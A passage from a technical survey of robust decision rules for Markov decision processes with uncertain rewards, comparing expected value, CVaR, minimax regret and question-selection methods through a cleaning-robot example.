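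The rule uses only the mean, so it ignores how far apart the possible reward functions are. If *w* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the mean is again 1 and the rule picks B, even though a user with *w* = 0.2 would prefer A and a user with *w* = 1.8 would prefer C. Picking B can be a reasonable compromise when the system makes many similar choices and gains and losses even out, but it is harder to justify to a single user who will live with the result.

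Maximizing expected value does not guarantee a good result under any particular reward function, and the average is only as good as the prior. For the robot, the prior has to place the mean on the correct side of 0.5 and 1.25. This should not be hard if the designer has data from earlier users, as Chajewska and colleagues did for prenatal diagnosis. Without such data, a uniform prior is as much of a guess as the interval's limits.

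Rare cases can cause another problem, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, a policy that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has almost the highest expected value. They prove that, when total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy within ε of the best expected value can pursue the wrong goal if the situations that would expose it make up no more than a fraction ε of training. A policy within ε of the smallest maximum regret loses at most ε under any mixture of situations. In their experiments, regret-based training produced fewer such failures than standard training but didn't eliminate them.

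This supports minimax regret when optimisation is imperfect, but the mouse is only loosely comparable to the robot. Because the mouse can see the maze, one policy can do well in every layout, and perfect optimisation would find it under either rule if training included every layout. The robot can't see *w*, so even with perfect optimisation it has to sacrifice some possible users' interests for others'.

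### Percentile and tail-risk rules

Between the average and the worst case lie rules that guard against the worst part of the posterior. A percentile rule picks the policy with the highest value that the system can promise with a given probability α:

max_*f* max {*x* : Pr(*r*·*f* ≥ *x*) ≥ α}

The promised value *x* is also called the value at risk. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed the rule for MDPs as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. With a uniform prior and α = 0.9, the robot can disregard weights above 1.8, which have a 10 percent probability. At 1.8, A is worth −8, B −0.2 and C 2, so the robot picks C. At α = 0.5 it plans for a weight of 1 and picks B, and at α = 0.2 it plans for a weight of 0.4 and picks A.

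Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some versions of percentile optimization can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Gaussian uncertainty about the rewards is convenient because a policy's value is then Gaussian too. With 90 percent probability, that value is at least its mean minus 1.28 standard deviations.

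Regan and Boutilier object that a percentile rule is neither fully Bayesian nor able to bound performance. If the posterior is right, the rule does give a bound that holds with probability α, but that bound does not cover the remaining cases. Suppose *w* is 0.2 with a probability of 95 percent and 2 with a probability of 5 percent. At α = 0.9, the rule selects A based only on the weight of 0.2, and it would still select A if the other weight were 200.

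Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value in the worst 1 − α of the posterior, so it does account for these cases. In the example, the worst tenth of the posterior is split equally between the weights 2 and 0.2. Policy A is worth −10 at weight 2 and 8 at weight 0.2, so its CVaR is their average, −1. The next table compares the rules.

| Policy | Worst value | Maximum regret | Expected value | 90% percentile | 90% CVaR |
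|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 12 | **7.1** | **8** | −1 |
| B | −1 | **3** | 5.84 | 6.2 | **2.6** |
| C | **2** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives two further reasons to prefer CVaR to the percentile rule. Optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general, whereas optimising CVaR over a sample of reward functions takes a single linear program. Value at risk, the measure used by the percentile rule, is also not a "coherent" measure of risk and can penalise hedging. Suppose two policies each fail under a different 8 percent of the posterior, so that each passes a 90 percent test. A coin flip between them fails the test because, although its failures are half as bad, they cover 16 percent of the posterior.

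Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose how much caution to apply by maximising

λ · E[value] + (1 − λ) · CVaR

BROIL is the expected-value rule when λ = 1 and depends only on the tail when λ = 0. For the robot with a uniform prior and α = 0.9, the worst tenth has an average weight of 1.9, so BROIL picks B if λ is above about 0.72 and C if it is lower. Brown and colleagues justify the blend with examples of bad behaviour at both extremes. A robot that plans for the worst might avoid every unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a cautious car might never merge onto a busy highway. A car that optimizes only for the average might drive over an unknown object.

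One test of the method used a factory machine with four stages of wear, where the system could replace parts or do nothing. The prior gave doing nothing a low average cost but a long tail of very high costs, which grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, the expected-value policy never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before it. Intermediate settings gave up a little expected value and greatly reduced the tail. These results depend on the assumed cost distributions, so they show how the rule behaves but not that factories should adopt it.

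A designer who uses a tail rule must also choose whether to average value or regret. With the uniform prior, the 90 percent CVaR of value favours C. But the average regret in the worst tenth of cases for each policy is 11 minutes for A, 2.8 for B and 7 for C, which favours B. Brown and colleagues found a similar difference in a grid of red and white cells, where a demonstrator had avoided red. The most cautious policy for value took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalised too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When they measured value relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely.

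Without a posterior, the system can still trade off performance under a best guess of the rewards against performance in the worst case. Xu and Mannor gave a method that finds all the efficient compromises between the two when only the rewards are uncertain. With a best guess of *w* = 1, choosing C over B loses the robot's user 1 minute if the guess is right and gains them 3 minutes if *w* is 2. Policy A is worse than B both under the best guess and in the worst case, so no efficient compromise uses it.

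### When randomising helps

Suppose the user has said that *w* is at most 1. Policy A now has a regret of 0 at *w* = 0 and 3 at *w* = 1. Policy B has the reverse, so each has a maximum regret of 3. If the robot flips a coin between them, its expected regret is 1.5 at both ends and no higher in between, because regret is convex in *w*. The coin flip halves the maximum regret because A and B do badly under different reward functions.

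The best odds depend on how much each policy can lose to the other. If B's advantage over A ranges from −*a* to *b*, with both numbers positive, choosing B with probability *q* gives an expected regret of *qa* at one end and (1 − *q*)*b* at the other. These are equal when

*q* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *w* is at most 0.75, B's advantage ranges from −3 to 1.5 minutes. To minimise its maximum regret, the robot should follow B a third of the time, which limits regret to 1 minute, compared with 1.5 minutes for always following A. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in deciding whether to give a treatment whose effect is uncertain. The minimax-regret rule involves randomising only if the effect could be either positive or negative. If randomising is impossible, the rule is to give the treatment when the largest possible benefit exceeds the largest possible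 harm.

On the full interval from 0 to 2, randomising between policies doesn't help the robot. Policy B has a regret of 3 at both ends, and mixing in A raises the regret at 2, while mixing in C raises it at 0. Under maximin, no mixture improves on C, because any mixture that includes A or B is worth less than 2 at *w* = 2.

Maximin can require randomising between actions. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0, but which one earns 1 is unknown. Always taking the same action has a worst-case value of 0. Choosing between them with equal probability at each step earns 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the expected-value rule, randomising never helps, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts and can't exceed the best of them.

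If the system can mix policies freely, it needs to consider only the possibly optimal ones. Regan and Boutilier report a proof by Xu and Mannor that some mixture of these always achieves minimax regret. In the earlier choice among A, C and E, policy E, which saves 3 minutes with 2 units of noise, minimised maximum regret only because the robot couldn't randomise. Following A on 40 percent of days and C on the rest reduces the maximum regret from 7 to 4.8.

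The guarantee applies to an average over the coin flips. If the robot flips a coin once, at installation, the user gets either A or B for good and may lose 3 minutes every day. Flipping it every day keeps the long-run average loss at or below 1.5 minutes a day, and so does alternating between the two. A one-off decision allows neither. Grand-Clément adds that randomising lets a random number generator make part of the decision, which may be hard to explain to a doctor. Lutz and colleagues exclude randomised policies mainly to keep their search manageable. They acknowledge that randomising may reduce regret in some problems, although their fixed policies already had close to zero regret in most tests.

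### How a third policy can change the ranking

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available, so its ranking of two policies can depend on a third. Suppose the robot can follow only C or E, again with *w* between 0 and 2 and no randomising. At *w* = 0, E saves 1 minute more than C, and at *w* = 2, C is 3 minutes better. The maximum regrets are 1 for C and 3 for E, so the rule picks C. If a software update adds policy A, the maximum regrets become 8 for C, 7 for E and 12 for A, so the rule picks E.

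The user would see the robot switch from C to E because of A, a new policy that it doesn't use. Adding A gives no information about how much noise bothers the user. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin, expected value and the tail rules avoid it when applied to value, because they score each policy independently of the other options.

Even when mixtures are allowed, adding a policy that the system never uses can change its choice. If only B and C are available, the mixture with the lowest maximum regret, 1.9, follows B 62.5 percent of the time and C the rest. If A is added, it becomes best to follow B all the time.

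One can reply that A is relevant, because once it exists, a user who doesn't mind noise loses 8 minutes by getting C, and a rule that limits losses from missed opportunities should respond to a new opportunity. This is convincing if the designer will have to answer to users who could have had A, but less so if the aim is only to satisfy the user's preferences, since whether C or E suits them better doesn't depend on A. In an MDP, the states, actions and transition probabilities at least fix the set of policies, so the ranking can't change just because someone lists more options.

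A designer who wants a relative measure but doesn't want new policies to change the ranking of old ones can compare every policy with a fixed baseline. Brown and colleagues use the demonstrator's behaviour. The ranking still depends on the choice of baseline, as the example of the old vacuum cleaner showed.

### The unit of value

The robot's values are in minutes, but dividing them by *w* converts them to units of noise, because one unit of noise cancels *w* minutes. Policy A is then worth 10/*w* − 10, B is worth 7/*w* − 4 and C is worth 2/*w*. To keep these values finite, suppose *w* is between 0.2 and 2.

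| Policy | Regret in minutes, *w* = 0.2 | Regret in minutes, *w* = 2 | Regret in noise, *w* = 0.2 | Regret in noise, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1.8 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. When regret is measured in minutes, the maximums are 12 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, so the rule picks B. When it is measured in units of noise, they are 6, 9 and 30, so the rule picks A. If the robot can choose at random each day, the best mixture also depends on the unit. In minutes, it is B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. In units of noise, it is A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9.

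The conversion multiplies each possible reward function by a positive number, 1/*w*, so every possible user still ranks the policies as before. But the multiplier is 5 at *w* = 0.2 and 0.5 at *w* = 2. Because minimax regret compares losses across reward functions, the conversion makes a loss at *w* = 0.2 count ten times as much as before relative to a loss at *w* = 2.

The choice of policy can also depend on the units when the rule is to maximize expected value. With a uniform prior on *w* from 0.2 to 2, this rule picks B whether value is measured in minutes or in units of noise. But if *w* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2, the expected values in minutes are −1 for A, 2.6 for B and 2 for C, so the rule picks B. In units of noise, they are 17.5, 15.25 and 5.5, so it picks A.

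Under the expected-value rule, changing the unit has the same effect as changing the prior. Dividing all values by *w* leads to the same choice as keeping them in minutes and replacing the prior *p*(*w*) with one proportional to *p*(*w*)/*w*. In the example, equal probabilities become 91 percent for 0.2 and 9 percent for 2, which lowers the mean weight from 1.1 to 0.36. A designer can therefore correct for the unit by adjusting the prior, but must first decide how much a minute lost by one possible user matters compared with a minute lost by another.

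The user's choices don't show which unit to use when comparing reward functions, because they are the same whatever the scale of the reward function. The right unit depends on what the designer is uncertain about. If a saved minute is worth about the same to every possible user, and users differ in how much noise bothers them, minutes are the right unit. If noise bothers everyone equally and users differ in how busy they are, units of noise are better. Often both vary, and then neither unit is clearly right.

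Another option is to rescale each reward function so that its best available policy is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. With *w* between 0.2 and 2, policy B then loses at most 0.3, while A and C can each lose 1, so minimax regret picks B whichever unit the designer started with. But this rescaling depends on which policies are available, so even a choice by expected value can then depend on policies that the system never uses. The unit affects the choice between possibly optimal policies but not which policies are possibly optimal, since that is determined by comparing policies under the same reward function.

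## Computing a robust policy and keeping to it over time

The cleaning robot has three policies and one unknown weight, so a small table is enough to find its minimax-regret policy. An MDP usually has far too many policies to list. When the reward function is known, a system can avoid listing them by planning backwards (dynamic programming). It finds the best action in each state at the last step, works out what each state is worth, and uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier. When the reward function is unknown, this method can fail to find the minimax-regret policy.

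### A fixed reward and a step-by-step adversary

Backward planning does work for some problems with uncertain transition probabilities. At each step, the system assumes the worst feasible probabilities for every action, as if an adversary had picked them. Grand-Clément shows that this gives the correct worst case if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. In that case, an adversary who can pick new probabilities at every step does no more damage to a policy based only on the current state than an adversary who must pick once.

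Rewards rarely vary independently in this way, because they depend on the same user's values. If noise bothers the user on Monday, it bothers them on Tuesday too. Suppose θ, a number between −1 and 1, is how much more the user cares about the kitchen than the hall. Plan X cleans the kitchen instead of the hall on the first of two nights, which earns θ, and does the reverse on the second, which earns −θ. Its total is 0 whatever θ is, so it is better than plan S, which earns −0.5 in total.

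A system that plans backwards takes the worst case for the second night, θ = 1, and then the worst case for the first, θ = −1. It therefore values X at −2 and picks S, although no user could get −2 from X. A user's rewards for the two nights are (θ, −θ), so the possible pairs lie on a diagonal of a square. An adversary who chooses θ separately each night can pick any pair in the square, including the corner (−1, −1).

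Backward planning is still safe for maximin if the system has only a separate lower and upper bound on each reward, because the worst case for any policy is then the lower bound everywhere. For minimax regret, even separate bounds are not enough. To make the regret of a policy *f* large, an adversary sets rewards high where a rival policy *g* spends more time than *f* and low where it spends less, so the worst case depends on both policies as a whole. Regan and Boutilier reject stage-by-stage planning for this reason, since it gives the adversary too much power. In the two-night example, minimax regret would still pick X under a step-by-step adversary, but X's maximum regret would appear to be 1.5 instead of 0. A system that asks questions until the maximum regret is small would then ask the user unnecessary questions.

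Regret does split into steps when the reward function is known. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, consider processes that end at a goal and have no discounting. There, the regret of a policy from state *s* is

reg(*s*) = Σ_*a* π(*s*, *a*) · [gap(*s*, *a*) + Σ_*s*′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · reg(*s*′)]

where π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*, and the gap is the value lost by taking *a* once and behaving optimally afterwards. Rigter and colleagues use this recursion to plan backwards when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. They later attached a corrigendum describing an error in the original paper, so their claim that the method is exact needs some caution. Independence is in any case the wrong assumption for a user's values. The gap at one step depends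 on the best value attainable later, so the same unknown weight enters the gap at every step.

### What is known about maximin policies

Visit frequencies avoid the problem because they describe a policy's whole course at once. A single reward function *r* then applies to all of it. If there are finitely many feasible reward functions, *r*₁ to *r*_*K*, Grand-Clément finds the maximin policy with one linear program:

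maximise *t* subject to *t* ≤ *r*ᵢ·*f* for every *i*

where *f* must satisfy the bookkeeping rule for visit frequencies. If the feasible set is a polytope, linear-programming duality replaces the worst case over the whole polytope with a finite set of linear constraints, so a linear program is again enough. The rewards need not vary independently.

Grand-Clément also proves that some maximin policy is memoryless, meaning that it looks only at the current state, provided that the feasible set is bounded and includes its boundary. For every policy that uses the history, there is a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies and therefore the same value for every *r*. The theorem covers only worst-case value, but the argument also applies to minimax regret, since a policy's regret also depends only on *r* and the policy's visit frequencies. The memoryless policy may have to randomise,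 as in the earlier example where one action earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0.

The theorem covers only policies that respond to past states and actions, not to past rewards. In that example, a system that could see its rewards would try one action and then stay with whichever was better. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 9.5, while randomising forever is worth 5. Memory of rewards therefore helps when exactly two reward functions are feasible. It stops helping in the worst case if all the averages of the two are also feasible, because both actions may then earn 0.5, leaving nothing to learn. A system that learned would still do better for most other reward functions in the set, which is a good reason not to judge it by the worst case alone.

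These results also assume that the transition probabilities are known. Grand-Clément shows that when rewards and transitions are both uncertain, and rewards can depend on the next state, even finding the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

### Computing minimax regret by generating constraints

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that computing minimax regret is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. Under maximin, the adversary minimises *r*·*f*, which is linear in *r*, but under minimax regret it maximises *V*(*r*) − *r*·*f*, where *V*(*r*) is the value of the best policy for *r*. This function is convex in *r*, so it can have local maxima at many corners of the polytope. If there are few corners, the system can compute *V* at each one and solve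 a linear program. But an MDP with ten states, five actions and separate bounds on each reward has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

Most of those corners turn out not to matter. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with few or none and add them as needed, a technique called constraint generation. It alternates between two optimisation problems. The master problem finds the best policy against a restricted adversary, who can use only the reward functions on a list:

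minimise δ subject to *r*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ·*f* ≤ δ for every *r*ᵢ on the list

Here *g*ᵢ is the best policy for *r*ᵢ, and *f* again satisfies the bookkeeping rule. This is a linear program, much like the one for an ordinary MDP. The subproblem then lifts the restriction on the adversary and searches the whole feasible set for the reward function under which the master problem's policy *f* has the largest regret.

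If this regret equals δ, the process stops, because no reward function outside the list gives *f* a larger regret and no other policy has a smaller maximum regret. If the regret is larger than δ, the system adds the new reward function to the list and solves the master problem again.

For the robot with *w* between 0 and 2, starting from policy A, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Weights on the list | Policy | δ | Largest regret found |
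|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A (arbitrary) | None | 12, at *w* = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | C | 0 | 8, at *w* = 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | B | 3 | 3 |

In every round, δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret and the largest regret found is an upper bound, so the system can stop early with a bound on how far its policy is from the best one. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly at first.

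The subproblem takes nearly all the computing time. Both *r* and *g* are unknown in it, so their product *r*·*g* is not linear. Regan and Boutilier remove the product by describing the rival policy through its value in each state. They add a variable for every state and action that is 1 if the rival takes that action and 0 otherwise. The value of a state can be no higher than the value of the action taken there, and a large constant switches off this constraint for all other actions. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has 50 such variables for ten states and five actions, and solving time grows faster than the number of states, so the exact method is practical only for small MDPs.

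A linear relaxation is much faster. It lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, so the subproblem is an ordinary linear program. This makes the rival's value wrong, because it can include part of the large constants. But the reward function that the relaxation finds is still feasible, and solving an ordinary MDP for that reward function gives a regret that *f* can actually have. In 100 runs on random MDPs, the error in minimax regret was well under 10 percent on average. The error in maximum regret was also small and did not grow with the number of states. For the problem with two computer servers, each calculation took less than three seconds.

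An average error of this size is acceptable for deciding what to ask next, but less so for a guarantee. The relaxation can miss the worst reward function, and when it is wrong, it underestimates the regret. A system that promises a user a maximum loss should solve the exact subproblem at least once, for the final policy.

### Using a list of possibly optimal policies

The rival policy in the subproblem is the best policy for some feasible reward function, so it is possibly optimal. If the system already has the full list of such policies, for example from πWitness, it can replace the mixed-integer program with a small linear program for each policy *g* on the list. Each linear program finds the feasible *r* that maximises *r*·(*g* − *f*), and the largest of these maximum values is the maximum regret of *f*. Regan and Boutilier found this roughly ten times as fast as the mixed-integer version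 on random MDPs with three to seven states. Xu and Mannor had earlier put the entire list into one large linear program, which took over 100 seconds once the list had more than 1,000 policies.

This is consistent with the hardness result. πWitness runs in time polynomial in the length of the list it produces, so minimax regret is easy to compute whenever few policies are possibly optimal. The hard cases have very long lists. Oh and Kim report that compiling the list takes much longer than using it.

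However, the system can compile the list of policies before the user arrives, so it only has to recompute regret after each answer. With 256 states and six reward dimensions, a partial list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 percent. The list took less than two hours to build on average, and each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds.

Regan and Boutilier also bound the error from using a partial list. If the list's largest shortfall from *V* is ε, the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the resulting policy's true maximum regret is at most 2ε above the smallest possible. The actual error can be much smaller. For the robot, the list with only A and C has a shortfall of 1.8 minutes but still gives the correct minimax regret of 3, because the largest regrets occur at weights of 0 and 2, where A and C are best.

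### Policies that may not randomise

Any of these linear programs can return a randomised policy. If the designer allows only deterministic policies, the choice is limited to the corners of the region of visit frequencies, and a linear program over the whole region no longer solves the problem. Lutz and colleagues study this case for a finite list of possible models, which may differ in transitions as well as rewards, and prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an uncertain MDP. Each state stands for a true-or-false variable, and the action there sets its value. Each model stands for one clause, and the process reaches a reward if some variable satisfies that clause. A policy with zero regret in every model exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. The models in this proof differ only in their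 transitions, so it does not show that the problem is as hard when only the rewards are uncertain.

The KAPS algorithm searches a tree in which each branch fixes or forbids an action in some state. For every model, it computes the best value attainable under those restrictions. If the loss in any model already exceeds the maximum regret of the best policy found so far, the algorithm drops the branch. To prepare several policies, an outer search divides the models into groups and the inner search finds a policy for each group.

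On 13 test problems with one policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal nine times, while an earlier mixed-integer program did so three times. In a taxi problem with unreliable passengers, KAPS reached a maximum regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the mixed-integer program and 35.4 for planning for the average of the models. But simple methods did well in the three versions of a maintenance problem where only costs were uncertain. One of them, which takes each model's best policy and keeps the one with the smallest maximum regret, matched KAPS every time. This method can't find a compromise policy that isn't the best for any single model, so three successes are weak evidence that it is safe for uncertain rewards in general.

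### When the rule changes its mind

A system that computes a robust policy may later have reason to abandon it, even if it has learned nothing about the user. Suppose *w* is between 0.4 and 2.2 and the robot can't randomise. Policy A needs a heavy brush, which the robot can attach only at its dock.

| Policy | Regret at *w* = 0.4 | Regret at *w* = 2.2 | Maximum regret | Maximum regret without A |
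|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 14 | Not available |
| B | 0.6 | 3.8 | **3.8** | 3.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | **3.4** |

At the dock, minimax regret picks B. The robot puts the brush away and sets off, which makes A unavailable. If it now applies the same rule to B and C, it picks C. At *w* = 0.4, the best alternative to C used to be A, worth 6 minutes, and is now B, worth 5.4, so C's largest regret has fallen to 3.4. As before, the choice between two policies depends on whether a third is available, but here the robot's own first step removes the third.

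Randomising makes the reversal smaller but does not remove it. With A available, the best mixture follows B on 56 percent of days and C on the rest. Without A, the share of B falls to 47 percent. If the robot instead chooses with a single coin flip and the coin lands on B, its maximum regret is again 3.8, and flipping again would reduce the expected figure to 1.8. In the search problem of *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), someone who can commit therefore does best by randomising once, at the start, and keeping to the result.

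*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) distinguishes two sources of inconsistency, changing opportunities and the arrival of information. Exact answers from a user do not cause inconsistency of the second kind. Each possible weight leads to only one answer, so the maximum regret of a plan is the largest of its maximum regrets after each answer. Choosing the policy that minimizes maximum regret after each answer therefore also minimizes it for the whole plan.

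When answers can be wrong, a robot may abandon its plan after hearing one. Suppose *w* is between 0 and 2, and the robot asks whether it is at least 1, knowing that the user answers wrongly 10 percent of the time. Before asking, the best plan without randomising is to follow A after a no and C after a yes. Its expected regret is highest for a weight just below 1, where it is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 minutes. Always following B has a maximum regret of 3. But the answer rules out no weights, so a robot that then applies minimax regret to the whole interval picks B, whatever the user answered.

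Maximin can also reverse, although a third option never affects how it ranks two others. In an example from Grand-Clément, a process lasts one step and starts in either of two states with equal probability. Its rewards depend on an unknown number *t* between 0 and 1. The best action in state 1 earns 1 − *t*. In state 2, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2*t* − 1. Taking the risky action half the time guarantees an average of 0.25 for every *t*, because its gains at high *t* make up for the low reward in state 1. A system that plans again once it is in state 2 no longer needs to hedge against a low reward in state 1, so it takes the safe action. The guarantee, as judged before the start, then falls to 0.

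### Commit, re-plan or keep counting lost options

The simplest response is to compute a policy once and follow it. The robot then keeps to B, and its maximum regret stays at 3.8 as judged from the dock. Storing a policy is easy for a machine, but the designer has to foresee every answer and change of circumstances the policy should respond to. It may also be hard to explain to a user why the robot follows B when its own rule, applied to its remaining options, favours C.

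If the robot re-plans instead, it ends up with C, whose maximum regret from the dock is 4.0. The extra 0.2 minutes is small, and there is a general limit on it. Suppose the feasible reward set stays the same and losing some options reduces the best attainable value by at most *L* for any reward function in the set. Then

maximum regret after re-planning ≤ maximum regret of the original policy + *L*

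The original policy is still available, so the new policy's maximum regret among the remaining options is no larger than the original's. Including the lost options in the comparison again adds at most *L*. Policy A is at most 0.6 minutes better than the alternatives, so re-planning could not have raised the maximum regret above 4.4 minutes. Re-planning is therefore fairly safe when the lost options were not worth much to any feasible user. It is riskier after an irreversible step that some users would have strongly opposed.

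A more sophisticated robot would foresee at the dock that it will later switch to C, so it would treat B as unattainable and choose between A and C. Such a robot may prefer to restrict its own later choices. If it could disable C by spending 0.1 minutes, B would have a maximum regret of 3.9, which is lower than C's 4.0. The robot would therefore disable C and follow B, although every possible user would be better off if it followed B without spending the extra 0.1 minutes.

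*Pandora's Box Reopened* analyses such foresight in a search for a prize, where each decision minimises the regret from that point on and takes later decisions as given. Without commitment, starting a search is less valuable because the searcher can't be sure of carrying it through, and this can make starting less likely. But the searcher may also start with a higher probability than under commitment, to preserve the later chances of finding the prize. A planner with foresight must also decide which alternatives to count when computing regret. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes that Hayashi counts only the plans that the decision maker would carry out, but considers other sets of alternatives equally defensible.

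The robot can avoid switching to C without committing if it keeps counting A in its regret calculation after putting the brush away. C's maximum regret then stays at 4.0, so the robot still chooses B. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) shows that including such forgone opportunities can make a large difference to behaviour, and characterises when including them guarantees a form of consistency. In an MDP, this means measuring every possible continuation's regret from the original starting point.

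The drawback of counting lost options is that the past affects the robot's choice even when it no longer affects what the robot can do. Two robots with the same remaining options and the same knowledge of the user could behave differently only because one of them once had the brush. That is reasonable only if the designer has to answer for missed opportunities. Counting lost options also doesn't help with the unreliable answer, since the robot loses no option in that case.

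Another response is to change the decision rule. Maximising expected value causes no such reversals if the system updates its posterior by Bayes' rule, because the best plan already contains the best choice after every answer. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* cites a result by Epstein and Le Breton that, under a few minimal assumptions, essentially every other rule is inconsistent in some problems. As a compromise, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) defines a form of minimax regret whose initial plan agrees with the choices that the decision maker's beliefs will support after each answer. The decision maker must specify those beliefs in advance, as a set for each possible answer, along with the probability of that answer.

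Suppose the robot with the unreliable user will treat every weight from 0 to 2 as possible after either answer. A consistent plan then follows B from the start, which avoids the reversal but raises the maximum expected regret from 2.8 minutes to 3. To use the answer at all, the designer must choose a narrower set of beliefs for each possible answer, which requires some of the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

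## Which question to ask next and when to stop

The system can recompute its policy after each answer, so the most direct way to judge a question is by how much its answer will improve the policy. This can take a long time to calculate, and many systems use a simpler measure, such as how much the answer will narrow the feasible reward set. The measures can disagree even when only one weight is unknown. In the cleaning robot examples below, *w* has a uniform prior between 0 and 2, the robot doesn't randomise and the user's answers are exact, unless stated otherwise.

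### Shrinking the feasible set

The simplest rule looks for the reward that the system knows least precisely. The gap for action *a* in state *s* is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = max *r*(*s*, *a*) − min *r*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* ranges over the feasible reward set. One of Regan and Boutilier's rules, "halve largest gap", picks the reward with the largest gap and asks whether it is at least the midpoint. Either answer then halves the gap. The robot has only one unknown, so it would ask whether *w* is at least 1.

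Comparison questions usually cut a polytope at an angle, so the gaps are a poor guide to what they remove. Cutting-plane methods aim the cut at the middle of the polytope instead, so that a large part disappears whichever answer the user gives. Zilberstein and colleagues use the analytic centre, the point that minimises

−Σᵢ log(slackᵢ)

where slackᵢ is the amount by which the point satisfies the *i*-th inequality. Near a wall, one of the slacks approaches zero and the sum grows without limit, so the centre stays away from all the walls. The system then constructs two outcomes that are equally good at the centre and asks the user to compare them. It makes them differ in the direction in which the sum changes most slowly, because the polytope tends to be widest there. In the simulations with six weights, where this method needed at most about 50 questions, comparisons of random pairs had still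 not located the weights after 250.

The method also works for some preferences that are not linear. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) applies it to people who distort probabilities and judge losses differently from gains. The paper uses straight pieces to approximate the curves that describe these attitudes, and designs questions about lotteries whose answers are still linear inequalities.

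None of these rules takes the decision into account. If the robot's user has already said that *w* is between 0.5 and 1.25, policy B is best for every value in that range, but a gap-halving system would still ask whether *w* is at least 0.875.

### Information gain

With a posterior, the system can measure its uncertainty by entropy, which counts likely reward functions more than unlikely ones. For possibilities with probabilities *p*ᵢ, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ·log₂ *p*ᵢ. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The information gain of a question *q* is the expected fall in entropy:

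IG(*q*) = *H*(*P*) − Σ_*y* Pr(*y*) · *H*(*P*_*y*)

Here *P* is the current posterior and *P*_*y* is the posterior after answer *y*. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) shows that the gain equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P*_*y* from *P*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The question with the highest gain is therefore the one that is expected to change the system's beliefs most.

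An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

IG(*q*) = *H*(answer) − E_*r*[*H*(answer given *r*)]

The first term is large when the system can't predict the user's answer, and the second is large when the user is close to guessing, so that even someone who knew the reward function couldn't predict the answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this measure to choose which pair of trajectories a robot shows a person.

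When answers are exact, the second term is zero. The two answers to "Is *w* at least 1?" are equally likely, so the question yields 1 bit, the most that any yes/no question can. For "Is *w* at least 0.8?", the chance of a yes is 60 percent, and the question yields

−0.4 · log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 · log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits

Systems usually pick the question with the highest immediate gain instead of planning several questions ahead. In experiments with synthetic data on health questions, *Project Hermes* (2026) found that choosing one question at a time gained 94 percent as much information as planning three questions ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. Planning ahead may therefore add little when the aim is to gain information, but it can matter much more when the aim is to make a good decision.

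### Expected value of information

The expected value of information measures a question's effect on the decision directly. Let *r̄* be the mean reward function now and *r̄*_*y* the mean after answer *y*. As the best policy for expected value depends only on the mean,

EVOI(*q*) = Σ_*y* Pr(*y*) · max_*f* *r̄*_*y*·*f* − max_*f* *r̄*·*f*

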